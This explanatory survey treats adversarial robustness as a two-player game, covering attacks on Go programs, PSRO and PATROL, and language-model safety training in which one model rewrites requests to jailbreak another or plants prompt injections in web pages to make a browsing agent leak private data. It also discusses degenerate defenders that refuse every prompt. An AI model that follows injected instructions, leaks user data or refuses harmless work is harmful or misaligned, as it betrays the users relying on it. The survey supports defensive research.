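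Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the program when the program used 512 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games even when the program used 65,536 visits.

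The extra training for this attack took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer itself, partly because the transformer had trained for only a small fraction of the time that KataGo had. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the vulnerability. A much deeper transformer might do better, but Tseng and colleagues consider the training process a more likely cause, since all the vulnerable programs appear to have learned mainly from self-play.

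KataGo's latest major release supports transformers, which, according to its release notes, are generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. The experiment gives no reason to think this change alone will remove the weakness.

### Populations of opponents

If self-play fails because its opponents are too similar, training against many different opponents should help. Czempin and Gleave tested this by training one protagonist against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting networks. The protagonist and the opponents took turns learning, and every opponent received as much training as the protagonist.

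One test used Laser Tag, a game in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating a self-play policy that had trained for 25 million. Against a policy trained with 80 opponents, it needed almost twice as many steps. Populations of 20, 40 and 60 opponents generally gave smaller improvements, though the results were noisy.

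The comparison looks less favorable if the attacker keeps training. Adversaries eventually outperformed the protagonists on average, so the population had delayed a successful attack but not prevented one. The adversaries' results against self-play policies got worse after about 20 million steps, and Czempin and Gleave suspect that this training was unstable.

Their other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the real target. The defender knows which one it is, and the aggressor has to work it out, partly from how the defender moves. At first, the researchers could not find an adversary that outperformed the regular opponent. They then let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on the game, and an adversary playing the defender earned almost twice the regular defender's reward. Like the strange postures of the fallen robots, the symbols are information that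 a good policy would ignore.

Training against two opponents removed most of this advantage, and using up to 16 made little further difference. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on the size of its state space. If so, the method might scale to some large games, but results from two small games are not enough to show whether it does.

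Training with a population of 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as training the protagonist alone. The self-play policies did not receive this extra computation, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of diversity from the benefit of more training. Czempin and Gleave argue that more self-play usually helps little once a policy has converged, so a designer with spare computing power can at least use it to train a population. They add that a defender can make attacks harder by limiting how many games outsiders may play against the policy.

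A designer can vary the environment as well as the opponent. MAESTRO, a method Samvelyan describes, chooses opponents and environments together because an opponent that is easy to beat in one environment may be hard to beat in another.

### Policy-space response oracles

A random population may contain many opponents with the same habits. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a more deliberate way to add opponents, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO, of which GRAD is a version, uses a table of results to choose a mixture of each player's existing policies, then adds a new policy trained against the other player's mixture. The mixture is often, but not necessarily, an equilibrium of the table. The "oracle" is whatever algorithm trains the new policy.

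In the runner's game, suppose each population starts with one policy, with the runner always going left and the guard always covering left. The runner's best response is to go right, so that policy joins its population. The guard already has its best response, which is to cover left. In the new table, the runner does best by always going right, and the guard's best response is to cover right. With that policy added, the table contains the entire game. At its equilibrium, the runner goes left a third of the time, the guard covers left two thirds of the time, and neither player can find a better response.

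Several other methods are special cases of this one and differ only in how they choose the mixture. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives repeated best response, which can cycle. Weighting past policies equally gives a form of fictitious play.

PSRO also provides its own measure of progress. If the oracle finds exact best responses, the exploitability of the two mixtures is the sum of what each player gains by switching to its best response. When neither player gains anything, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game this must happen eventually, although it may take as long as the worst case for GRAD.

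A learned oracle weakens this guarantee. If reinforcement learning misses a profitable response, PSRO appears to have converged when it has not. In Go, the oracle would have to discover something like the cyclic attack, which took hundreds of GPU-days to find even when researchers were looking for a weakness. Each round also needs a new training run, and the table grows with the product of the two population sizes. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play PSRO requires.

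Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO partly on a problem they call joint policy correlation, in which agents that learn together can become so dependent on each other's behavior that they do badly with a partner or opponent from another training run. PSRO reduced this problem considerably in coordination games. In a competitive card game, it produced policies that could exploit weak opponents without becoming very exploitable themselves.

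Results against newly trained attackers are mixed. GRAD outperformed the methods that Liang and colleagues compared it with, but new attackers won the great majority of their matches against the PSRO policies in Ding's fighting game. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible remedy for KataGo's weakness but did not test it. They also suggest DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego using a method designed to approximate an equilibrium without keeping a population.

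### Letting the adversary learn faster

Other methods keep a single pair of learners but make one learn faster than the other. Suppose the runner adjusts its probability of going left, $p$, in small steps, while the guard switches to a best response after every step. If $p$ is above 1/3, the guard covers left and the runner earns $(1-p)/2$, so the runner gains by lowering $p$. If $p$ is below 1/3, the guard covers right and the runner earns $p$, so the runner gains by raising it.

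The runner therefore moves towards 1/3 from either side. If it changes $p$ by 0.01 times the slope of its reward, it ends up moving back and forth between about 0.328 and 0.343, where its exploitability is at most 0.005. In the previous section's example, both players learned at the same speed and circled the equilibrium without getting closer.

Liu and colleagues, who studied attackers with only partial control of an opponent, turned this idea into a defence with a convergence proof. In one version, the adversary computes an exact best response before each small update of the victim. The other replaces the best response with an ordinary learning step, but makes the adversary's steps much larger than the victim's. For both versions, they prove that after enough updates $T$,

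$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{exploitability}(\pi_t)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\,\text{exploitability}(\pi)+\delta$$

where $\pi_t$ is the victim's policy after $t$ updates and $\delta$ is any tolerance above zero. With exact best responses, the necessary number of updates grows with $1/\delta^2$.

This average is over the exploitability of the individual policies, so most of them have to be good. A designer can pick one at random from the training run and expect it to be close to the most robust policy possible. In fictitious play, by contrast, the average policy becomes hard to exploit even if every individual policy remains easy to beat.

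The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, which rules out neural networks. It also assumes that training games start in a wide enough range of states. Liu and colleagues measure this with a coefficient that compares how often play visits each state with how often games start there, and the guarantee is useful only if the coefficient is not too large. The number of updates grows polynomially with the number of states, which would make training infeasible in Go.

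The two learning speeds may also have to be very different. In the second version, the victim's step size is proportional to $\delta^8$ and the adversary's to $\delta^4$. For a tolerance of $\delta = 0.1$, the adversary's step size is on the order of 10,000 times the victim's, so the victim learns extremely slowly.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and in a simulated sumo game. In Kuhn poker, the version with exact best responses reached the lowest exploitability, and the two-speed version came close when the adversary was fast enough. In the sumo game, they trained a new attacker against each finished policy. The attackers did worse against the policy trained at two speeds than against those from equal-speed training, self-play and fictitious play. These results are encouraging, but neither game satisfies the conditions of the theorem, because Kuhn poker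 has hidden cards and the sumo policies are neural networks.

### A proof for neural networks

Guo and colleagues report a proof that their defence, PATROL, converges to an approximate equilibrium even with neural networks and the complicated reward landscapes of simulated robots.

The method keeps a small population of policies for each player, two in most of the experiments. In each round, it uses PPO to train every policy against the strongest opponent in the other population. At the end, it plays the policies against each other and keeps the strongest one for each player. Guo and colleagues assume that the value function is smooth and differentiable, that the learning rate is within certain limits, and that the value network is accurate enough.

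The proof appears to need a further assumption. It derives an inequality that relates the slope of the value function to the gain from one small training step, then applies it to the whole distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. This is valid if the value function is concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's, meaning that neither player's reward has separate peaks where training could get stuck. But the theorem is supposed to hold without that condition.

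One of Guo and colleagues' own test games illustrates the problem. Player 1 picks $x$ to make the following function as small as possible, and player 2 picks $y$ to make it as large as possible, with both numbers between −50 and 50:

$$f(x,y)=x^3-9x^2-2y^2x^3$$

The PATROL paper gives $x=6$, $y=0$ as the equilibrium and reports that its method finds it. There $f$ is −108, but if player 2 stays at $y=0$, player 1 can lower $f$ to −147,500 by choosing $x=-50$. The point is therefore only a local equilibrium, which the method is meant to avoid.

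PATROL may still be a good training method. Guo and colleagues tested it on four simulated-robot games, a simulated version of Pong, and the strategy game StarCraft II. In Kick and Defend, Bansal and colleagues' ready-made agents won 12% of games in one role and 30% in the other against PATROL's policies, compared with 52% and 50% against policies from ordinary self-play. In Sumo Ants, there was almost no difference.

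On average, new adversaries trained against a finished PATROL policy beat it less often than the opponent that had trained alongside it did. New adversaries trained against finished self-play policies beat them more often than the original training partners did.

Guo and colleagues take the first result as confirmation of their guarantee. But it also shows that the new adversaries were not best responses, since an existing opponent did better. Another attacker might do better than both.

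Even if the proof held, it would guarantee a player only the value of the game, not any particular win rate, and that value may be low for a player in an unfavorable role. Guo and colleagues also say that their guarantee does not cover games where players take turns, such as Go and poker.

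## Language model safety training as a two-player game

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some users look for jailbreaks, wordings that get past the refusal. In a related attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for somebody else. Training a model to resist attacks collected in advance is a single-agent problem, but it becomes a two-player game when the developer also trains a second model to invent the attacks.

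### From a list of prompts to an opponent

With a fixed collection of prompts $D$, the state is a prompt $x$, the action is the model's whole answer $y$, and the reward $r(x,y)$ comes from a judge, usually another language model. The episode ends after one answer. The developer looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

*AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) treats a model's complete response as one action, rather than counting each token (a small piece of the response) as an action, because no other player can intervene between tokens.

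In the game, an attacker's policy $\pi_A$ replaces the collection. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

If the attacker is frozen, its prompts follow a fixed distribution and the defender faces a single-agent problem again. Automated red teaming usually freezes the defender instead, which gives the attacker a single-agent problem.

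This game is a single exchange in which the attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers, and neither move affects a later state. In a multi-step Markov game, a move changes the state the players face next. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) models a competitive dialogue this way. The players take turns speaking, the state includes the conversation so far and each player's private information, and the players receive rewards at the end. An attacker in such a game can open with a harmless message to prepare a later move.

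Agents that use tools also play over many steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) define a game for a web-browsing agent in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* and call their method ARLAS.

| | Fixed prompts | One exchange | Browser agent (ARLAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A prompt from the collection | A request, then the attacker's version of it | The task and the current web page |
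| Attacker's action | None | Rewrite the request | Insert text into the page |
| Defender's action | Answer | Answer | Choose a tool call, such as a click |
| Next state | None | None | The page that follows the tool call |
| Reward | After the answer | After the answer | When the task ends or private data leaks |

The browser agent also sees private user data that the attacker cannot see, so the game has hidden information, like poker.

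### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model to both attack and defend. As the attacker, the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, aiming to make a harmful request harder to recognise as harmful, or a harmless one look suspicious while staying harmless. The same model then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, it reasons privately before writing the text that the other role sees.

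The method is based on a theorem about a simplified game. A harmful answer earns the defender −1, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and a bare refusal earns 0. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave a harmful answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and limit the defender's payoff to −1, so an attacker playing a best response must already do at least as well. But the defender could then gain by refusing everything, which earns 0, so the pair was not in equilibrium.

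The assumption that a refusal scores 0 gives the defender a safe alternative. The argument depends on a refusal scoring higher than a harmful answer on every prompt, not on the score being exactly 0. A judge that rewarded only helpfulness would violate this condition.

A model that refuses every prompt can satisfy the theorem, even though it is useless. Suppose refusal is the best possible answer to at least one harmful prompt. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the two are in equilibrium.

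The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. For a model that samples, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the equilibrium attacker uses one prompt that keeps the defender's average reward at 0. The defender could answer a different prompt helpfully 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, and harmfully the other 40%, for a reward of −1. Its average reward on that prompt is 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to send it, and the harmful answers remain.

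The training reward is more demanding. It has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when appropriate. The table shows the defender's total if each part is worth 1 point. The attacker receives the negative of that total.

| Prompt | Answer | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
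| Harmless | Safe answer without a refusal | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 |

Every prompt has some answer with a reward of 2, so a defender can in principle guarantee that reward. At equilibrium it must therefore receive 2 on every prompt. If the judge labels everything correctly, this means the defender refuses all harmful requests and answers all harmless ones.

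Two smaller rewards, for using the required format and for preserving the intent of the original request, are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as approximate constraints on the players' policies. They also note that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Self-play often doesn't reach an equilibrium, as happened with the Go programs.

### What self-play changed

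Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Their main baseline trained only the defender, on fixed prompts. The comparison below is for Qwen2.5-14B, and both methods also trained on ordinary answers written by the original model to preserve its conversational ability.

| Measure (%) | Original | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
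|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Harmful answers, "Do Anything Now" prompts | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Answers to harmless prompts that look harmful | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Wins against GPT-4o in AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary instructions | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

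Self-play did better than fixed prompts on three of the four harm tests and slightly worse on the fourth. The trained model was still far from the theorem's equilibrium, where the first four rows would all be 0. The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, so that test is not fully independent.

Training on ordinary answers traded some safety for ability. Without it, self-play cut the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak to 27.2%, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 21.0%. Llama 3.1-8B lost some ability even with this training, as its AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 67.5% to 21.4%.

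Self-RedTeam also reduced the success of attack methods not used in training. PAIR, which revises a prompt after seeing the victim's answer, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so the defender gets no practice against an attacker who builds up to a request over several turns.

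### The dispute over zero-sum rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the zero-sum reward and the shared weights. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. They argue that a shared model gets conflicting training signals from its two roles, and that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe as a defender. A safety-trained model may also refuse to play the attacker.

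AdvGame avoids zero-sum rewards because they let the attacker win without causing any harm. Suppose the attacker finds a prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish. Gibberish is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer, so the defender scores badly and a zero-sum attacker scores well. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

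| Answer to a harmful request | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the harmful help | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| Steers to safe information | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Gibberish | Loses | Wins | Loses |

This objection applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam's own reward. Its judge would presumably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, so a defender that produced gibberish would get 0 after a harmful prompt and the full 2 after a harmless one. The attacker would therefore gain little by provoking gibberish. The greater risk is that the defender can answer harmless prompts badly without losing reward, which may be why training on ordinary answers mattered so much.

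Without a zero-sum reward, AdvGame also loses the minimax guarantee. Its equilibrium defender may do badly against an attacker who does want gibberish, for example to disrupt a service.

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each policy is a table and a penalty keeps the models close to their starting points. But their derivation lets the defender's best answer depend on the original request, which the real defender never sees. If the attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same prompt, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker starts from each.

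Other researchers still prefer zero-sum rewards. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model for both roles, argues that these rewards stabilise self-play and prevent solutions in which both players' scores rise together.

### Results for separate models

AdvGame also has the judge pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them. The models learn from these preferences. To generate training text, AdvGame uses a running average of each model's recent weights, which changes more slowly than the model itself.

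The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. TAP is related to PAIR, while GCG uses the victim model's weights to find disruptive strings of characters that are often unreadable.

| Measure (%) | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Successful attacks, PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
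| Successful attacks, TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| Successful attacks, GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Answers to harmless prompts that look harmful | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Arena-Hard, a test of ordinary ability | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

AdvGame was much safer against readable attacks but had no advantage against GCG. Its attacker stays close to normal language, so the defender never trains against unreadable strings.

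The results for Llama 3.1-8B were less favorable. AdvGame reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model also answered only 69.9% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, down from 98.8%. A version of Self-RedTeam that Paulus and colleagues trained themselves answered 72.8% of these prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6% for theirs. The two teams used different judges, but the version Paulus and colleagues trained may also have been weaker than the original.

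AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways, so its lead does not settle the dispute about zero-sum rewards. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that keeps the separate models and the new attacker reward but learns from scores, as Self-RedTeam does. This version gave harmful answers to 14.9% of HarmBench prompts and 22.3% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The full AdvGame method did much better than both.

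Removing other parts of AdvGame one at a time gave the following rates of harmful answers.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaging of recent weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

The attacker in the second row learned only to produce prompts in the right format, so the defender faced something close to a single-agent problem. The defender still became much safer than the original model. Training the attacker roughly halved the remaining harmful answers on WildJailbreak, but weight averaging and the type of judge mattered more.

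### Keeping attacks varied

A learning attacker is useful only if it keeps finding different attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using one tactic. In self-play, where both sides learn, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. But *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that variety can also collapse in self-play, at least with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt.

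ARLAS keeps earlier versions of the attacker, as many forms of self-play do with past opponents. The agent trains against all of them, while the attacker trains only against the latest agent.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defenders, using about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses. It may edit only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, to match what a realistic outsider could do, but it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack.

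### Rewards for tool-using agents

Wang and colleagues call the ARLAS game zero-sum, but their rewards are not.

| Outcome | Attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private data leaks | +1 | −1 |
| Agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| Agent fails or runs out of time | −1 | −1 |

The attacker gains nothing from obstructing the agent alone, so it concentrates on stealing the data. But an agent that expects to fail has no incentive to protect the data, because the penalty is the same for failing as for leaking.

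*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) gives the attacker the negative of the defender's average reward, which combines safety and usefulness, so the attacker can also gain by making the defender less useful. GPT-Red's rewards are usually asymmetric, in that the attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.

### Attackers not seen in training

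ARLAS made only a small difference on AgentDojo, a set of tasks and attacks that its agents had not trained on. The attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen3 14B. AgentDojo's attacks already rarely succeeded against these agents, so the test could show little improvement.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) distinguishes tests that use a released pool of attacks from tests where the attacker learns from the defender during the evaluation. A fixed pool makes defenders easy to compare, while an adaptive attacker can find weaknesses that the pool misses.

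OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 both on a fixed set of attacks and on new attacks adapted to it. The company had trained this model on attacks generated by GPT-Red, so the game produced the training data, but GPT-5.6's own training was closer to single-agent training. Wallace and colleagues corrected one grading error, and the corrected results showed that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set people had written for a 2025 competition. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and could test drafts on GPT-5.6, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.

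On the hardest held-out attacks and unfamiliar types of task, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. People had written the competition attacks for earlier models, and GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A harder test would be to train an attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, as researchers did with KataGo.

The number of attempts also matters. *SecPO* (2026) combines adversarial training with a new objective that moves a model towards the predicted responses of an ideal, injection-resistant model. An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed injections.

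Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, tested a small web agent against Kimi-K3, a leading language model and a much stronger attacker than any the agent had faced in training. The agent first trained on tasks of suitable difficulty, then against a learning attacker, with a model simulating the web pages throughout. The learning attacker earned a reward only when its injection turned a successful run into a failure, so it got no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

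| Tasks completed (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| Attackers from training | 48.1 | 57.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 23.0 | 30.7 |

The improvement carried over to Kimi-K3, but the agent also got better at tasks without an attack. Practice on ordinary tasks alone raised task completion against the training attackers to about 54% before the agent had encountered any of them. Yet skipping that practice lowered the final result under attack by only 0.44 percentage points. Either kind of training seems to provide much of the benefit.

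The agent still failed more than two thirds of the tasks under Kimi-K3's attacks, but some of those tasks may have become impossible. When the simulator adds an injection to a page, it can remove a control that the agent needs, and Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether each task could still be completed.

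## Why competitive games are used to study robustness

When AdvSim2Real's web agent failed a task under attack, it was not always clear whether the agent had made a mistake or the attack had made the task impossible. This problem is largely absent in Go. The adversary could only place stones or pass, and KataGo was far ahead for most of each game, so KataGo must have lost through its own mistakes.

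Competitive games have other attractions for people who study robustness, though some of them hold up better than others.

### Realistic moves and a clear goal

In a competitive game, the rules determine what an attacker can do. Like a pedestrian near a self-driving car, an opponent can influence what the policy under attack observes only through its own actions.

In these games, the attacker's moves may be more realistic than its access to the victim. The adversaries in the robot games practised against a frozen victim for millions of time steps, and the Go adversary could query KataGo's network at will. That access was realistic for KataGo, which anyone can download, but the owner of a private system can limit both practice and queries. Some real attackers also have powers that no game would include, such as control of a surgical robot's camera feed.

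An opponent in a zero-sum game such as Go also has an obvious goal, which is to win. Czempin and Gleave give this as a reason for studying such games. In other settings, researchers have to choose the attacker's goal. For example, AdvGame and Self-RedTeam differ on whether an attacker should gain when a language model answers in gibberish.

Researchers who use games also don't have to choose a perturbation size. In Go, for example, the attacker may make any legal move. Work on image attacks usually limits how far each pixel may change, mostly for convenience. Gleave and colleagues cite earlier arguments that real attackers can make large changes and that small changes only approximate the true worst case.

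Researchers who test robustness in games have to choose how much compute an attacker may use for training. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo's final defended network nearly always beat two attackers trained with little compute but lost most of its games to one trained with more. A claim of robustness in Go therefore depends on the attacker's compute budget. This budget is easier to interpret than a limit on changes to an image's pixels because researchers can compare it with the compute used to train the victim.

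### Good play and robust play

An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees the minimax value, so a designer who finds one gets both good play and robustness. Tseng and colleagues contrast Go with image classification, where research suggests a fundamental trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack.

A milder trade-off remains in games where players have to guess. The minimax runner earned less against a careless guard than a runner who always went left. A perfect Go player would be unexploitable without giving up any wins, but a network with limited training may have to lose some strength to become more robust, as KataGo's did over nine rounds of defensive training.

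Researchers also expect policies trained in zero-sum games to be especially hard to break, because self-play already resembles adversarial training: the policy trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Czempin and Gleave add that a policy trained where cooperation is rewarded may have learned to rely on other agents in ways an attacker can exploit. If even a policy trained against opponents fails, there is less reason to trust one trained without them.

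How much protection self-play gives depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) froze policies in several games and trained a new attacker against each one. In Hex, a board game in which self-play did not cycle, plain self-play produced the policies that were hardest to exploit, and attackers won 25% of games against them. In Connect Four and Othello, policies were harder to exploit if training also pulled them towards a slowly changing reference policy. Training by self-play is therefore weak evidence that a victim was hard to beat. It is better to compare how newly trained attackers do against the victim and against other policies for the same game.

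### Failures that need no enemy

Gleave and colleagues suggest using adversaries to find failures even where nobody is hostile. Suppose a robot falls once in 100,000 ordinary walks. A test of 10,000 random walks has about a 10% chance of including a fall, whereas an adversary can search for the conditions that cause one. Samvelyan describes a similar search for language models, called Rainbow Teaming, which repeatedly alters prompts and keeps those that produce bad answers. It covers question answering as well as safety, and a wrong answer can mislead a user who isn't attacking the model.

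An adversary shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. KataGo's weakness against rings matters a lot to someone facing a determined opponent, but much less to someone using the program to review normal games, where such rings are rare. A designer whose system faces no adversary needs to estimate how often the failure occurs under ordinary conditions before spending much effort on a repair.

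### When the other player is not an enemy

Most encounters between people, or between people and machines, are partly cooperative. Suppose a car merging into traffic receives a reward of 1 if another driver makes room and −10 if that driver closes the gap and the cars collide.

| Car's reward | Other driver makes room | Other driver closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 1 | −10 |
| Car waits | 0 | 0 |

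Merging is worthwhile if more than about 91% of drivers make room. If 99% do, the average payoff from merging is 0.89. But a driver who wants a crash can reduce the payoff to −10, so the best policy among ordinary drivers is highly exploitable. The minimax policy is perfectly robust because it never merges, but that means the car never gets onto the highway.

This is why Gleave and colleagues avoided driving, but avoiding the problem doesn't help someone designing a car. One answer is to limit how hostile the other driver can be. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) adds a penalty to each player's objective, which lets a designer choose any point between a worst-case controller and an ordinary game-theoretic solution.

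A simple range has a similar effect in the merging example. If the car allows for 95% to 100% of drivers making room, merging is worth at least 0.45. If it allows for a rate as low as 90%, merging could be worth −0.1, so the car waits. The designer still has to choose a perturbation size, although data on real drivers can inform the choice.

A policy can also become too cautious when the adversary makes a task impossible, as in Lava World. Lanier and colleagues removed this cause by penalising the adversary for creating impossible conditions.

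Methods other than adversarial training can also produce cautious policies. According to *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025), domain randomisation, which trains a robot in many randomly varied simulations, tends to make policies conservative.

### Simulators and frozen victims

A weakness found in a simulated wrestling match may depend on how the simulator handles contact between two bodies, so it may not appear in a real robot. Only a test on hardware can show convincingly whether it does. This is much less of a concern in Go, because the attacked program plays the same game in the laboratory as it does online.

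Another objection is that a deployed program may change before an attacker has finished training. Designers of safety-critical systems often freeze them after validation, but even frequent updates may not stop an attacker. The attack on KataGo's May 2024 network used 293 GPU-days of extra training, which would take less than five days if the work could be divided perfectly among 64 graphics processors. Updates stopped KataGo from losing to old adversaries, so they help against attackers who lack the resources to retrain.

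These arguments support using competitive games to test whether a training method can produce a robust policy at all. But whether a zero-sum game is the right model for a particular policy depends on who or what can cause it to fail, as the following cases show.

### A walking robot with noisy sensors

A four-legged robot inspecting a tunnel may misjudge its own tilt, receive a sudden change of command, or slip, even with no opponent present. A single-agent model with a limited adversary fits these problems well, using a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) for sensor errors and a robust MDP for pushes and slips.

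Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against controllers for a robot called ANYmal. They used field experience to limit what the adversary could change. Modern sensors measure joint angles almost perfectly, so the adversary could not change those readings, but it could change the estimate of the robot's orientation, which is often wrong. It could also change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction. Unrestrained adversaries tended to jump between opposite extremes, so the researchers added a penalty that made the disturbances smoother and more like real sensor errors.

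The robot earns most of its reward by following the commanded speed, so a zero-sum adversary, whose reward is the negative of the robot's, might just slow it down. Shi and colleagues instead penalised the adversary for every moment the robot stayed up, and gave it smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its joints. The adversary learned to make the robot fall on flat ground, even though the robot's controller had already been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition.

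A two-player game between robots would not expose the robot being trained to sensor errors, because a physical opponent can trip it but cannot corrupt its estimate of its own tilt. The robot might also learn to resist wrestling moves that it would never face in a tunnel.

Shi and colleagues recommend training the robot on a mix of adversarial and ordinary random disturbances, because too many adversarial ones make it overcautious. The designer then needs to attack the retrained robot again, because it may withstand only the kinds of disturbance it was trained on. In a simple simulation, they first trained the robot to withstand sideways pushes in only one direction. A new adversary that could push both ways brought the robot down again, mostly by pushing from the side the first adversary could not use.

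The final tests need a real robot. Shi and colleagues tested attacks on hardware but could apply their adversary's forces only in simulation. *ADAPT* (2026) instead estimates disturbances as the robot walks and gives the estimate to its policy. On a real humanoid, the estimator detected the onset and relative size of known disturbances, but its errors were larger than in simulation, partly because of joint friction and inaccuracies in the motor model.

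### A car among other drivers

The main danger to a merging car comes from drivers who misjudge a gap or refuse to make room, and only rarely from someone who wants a crash. The suitable model is therefore a general-sum Markov game in which the other drivers have their own goals and a limited adversary represents the dangerous ones.

A single-agent model would miss how other drivers respond to the car. If the car edges towards a gap, the driver behind may slow down. Recorded traffic cannot show how that driver would have responded to a different move. A zero-sum model includes responses, but it wrongly assumes that the other driver is trying to minimize the car's reward, so the car learns to wait forever.

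Czempin and Gleave describe a 2021 method by Kuutti and colleagues that partly solves both problems. The car first learns by imitating a driver, then trains against several adversarial cars that learn at the same time and try to cause collisions. A penalty for departing from the original policy helps the car keep driving normally. Kuutti and colleagues also found that adversaries limited to causing preventable collisions could still make the original policy crash.

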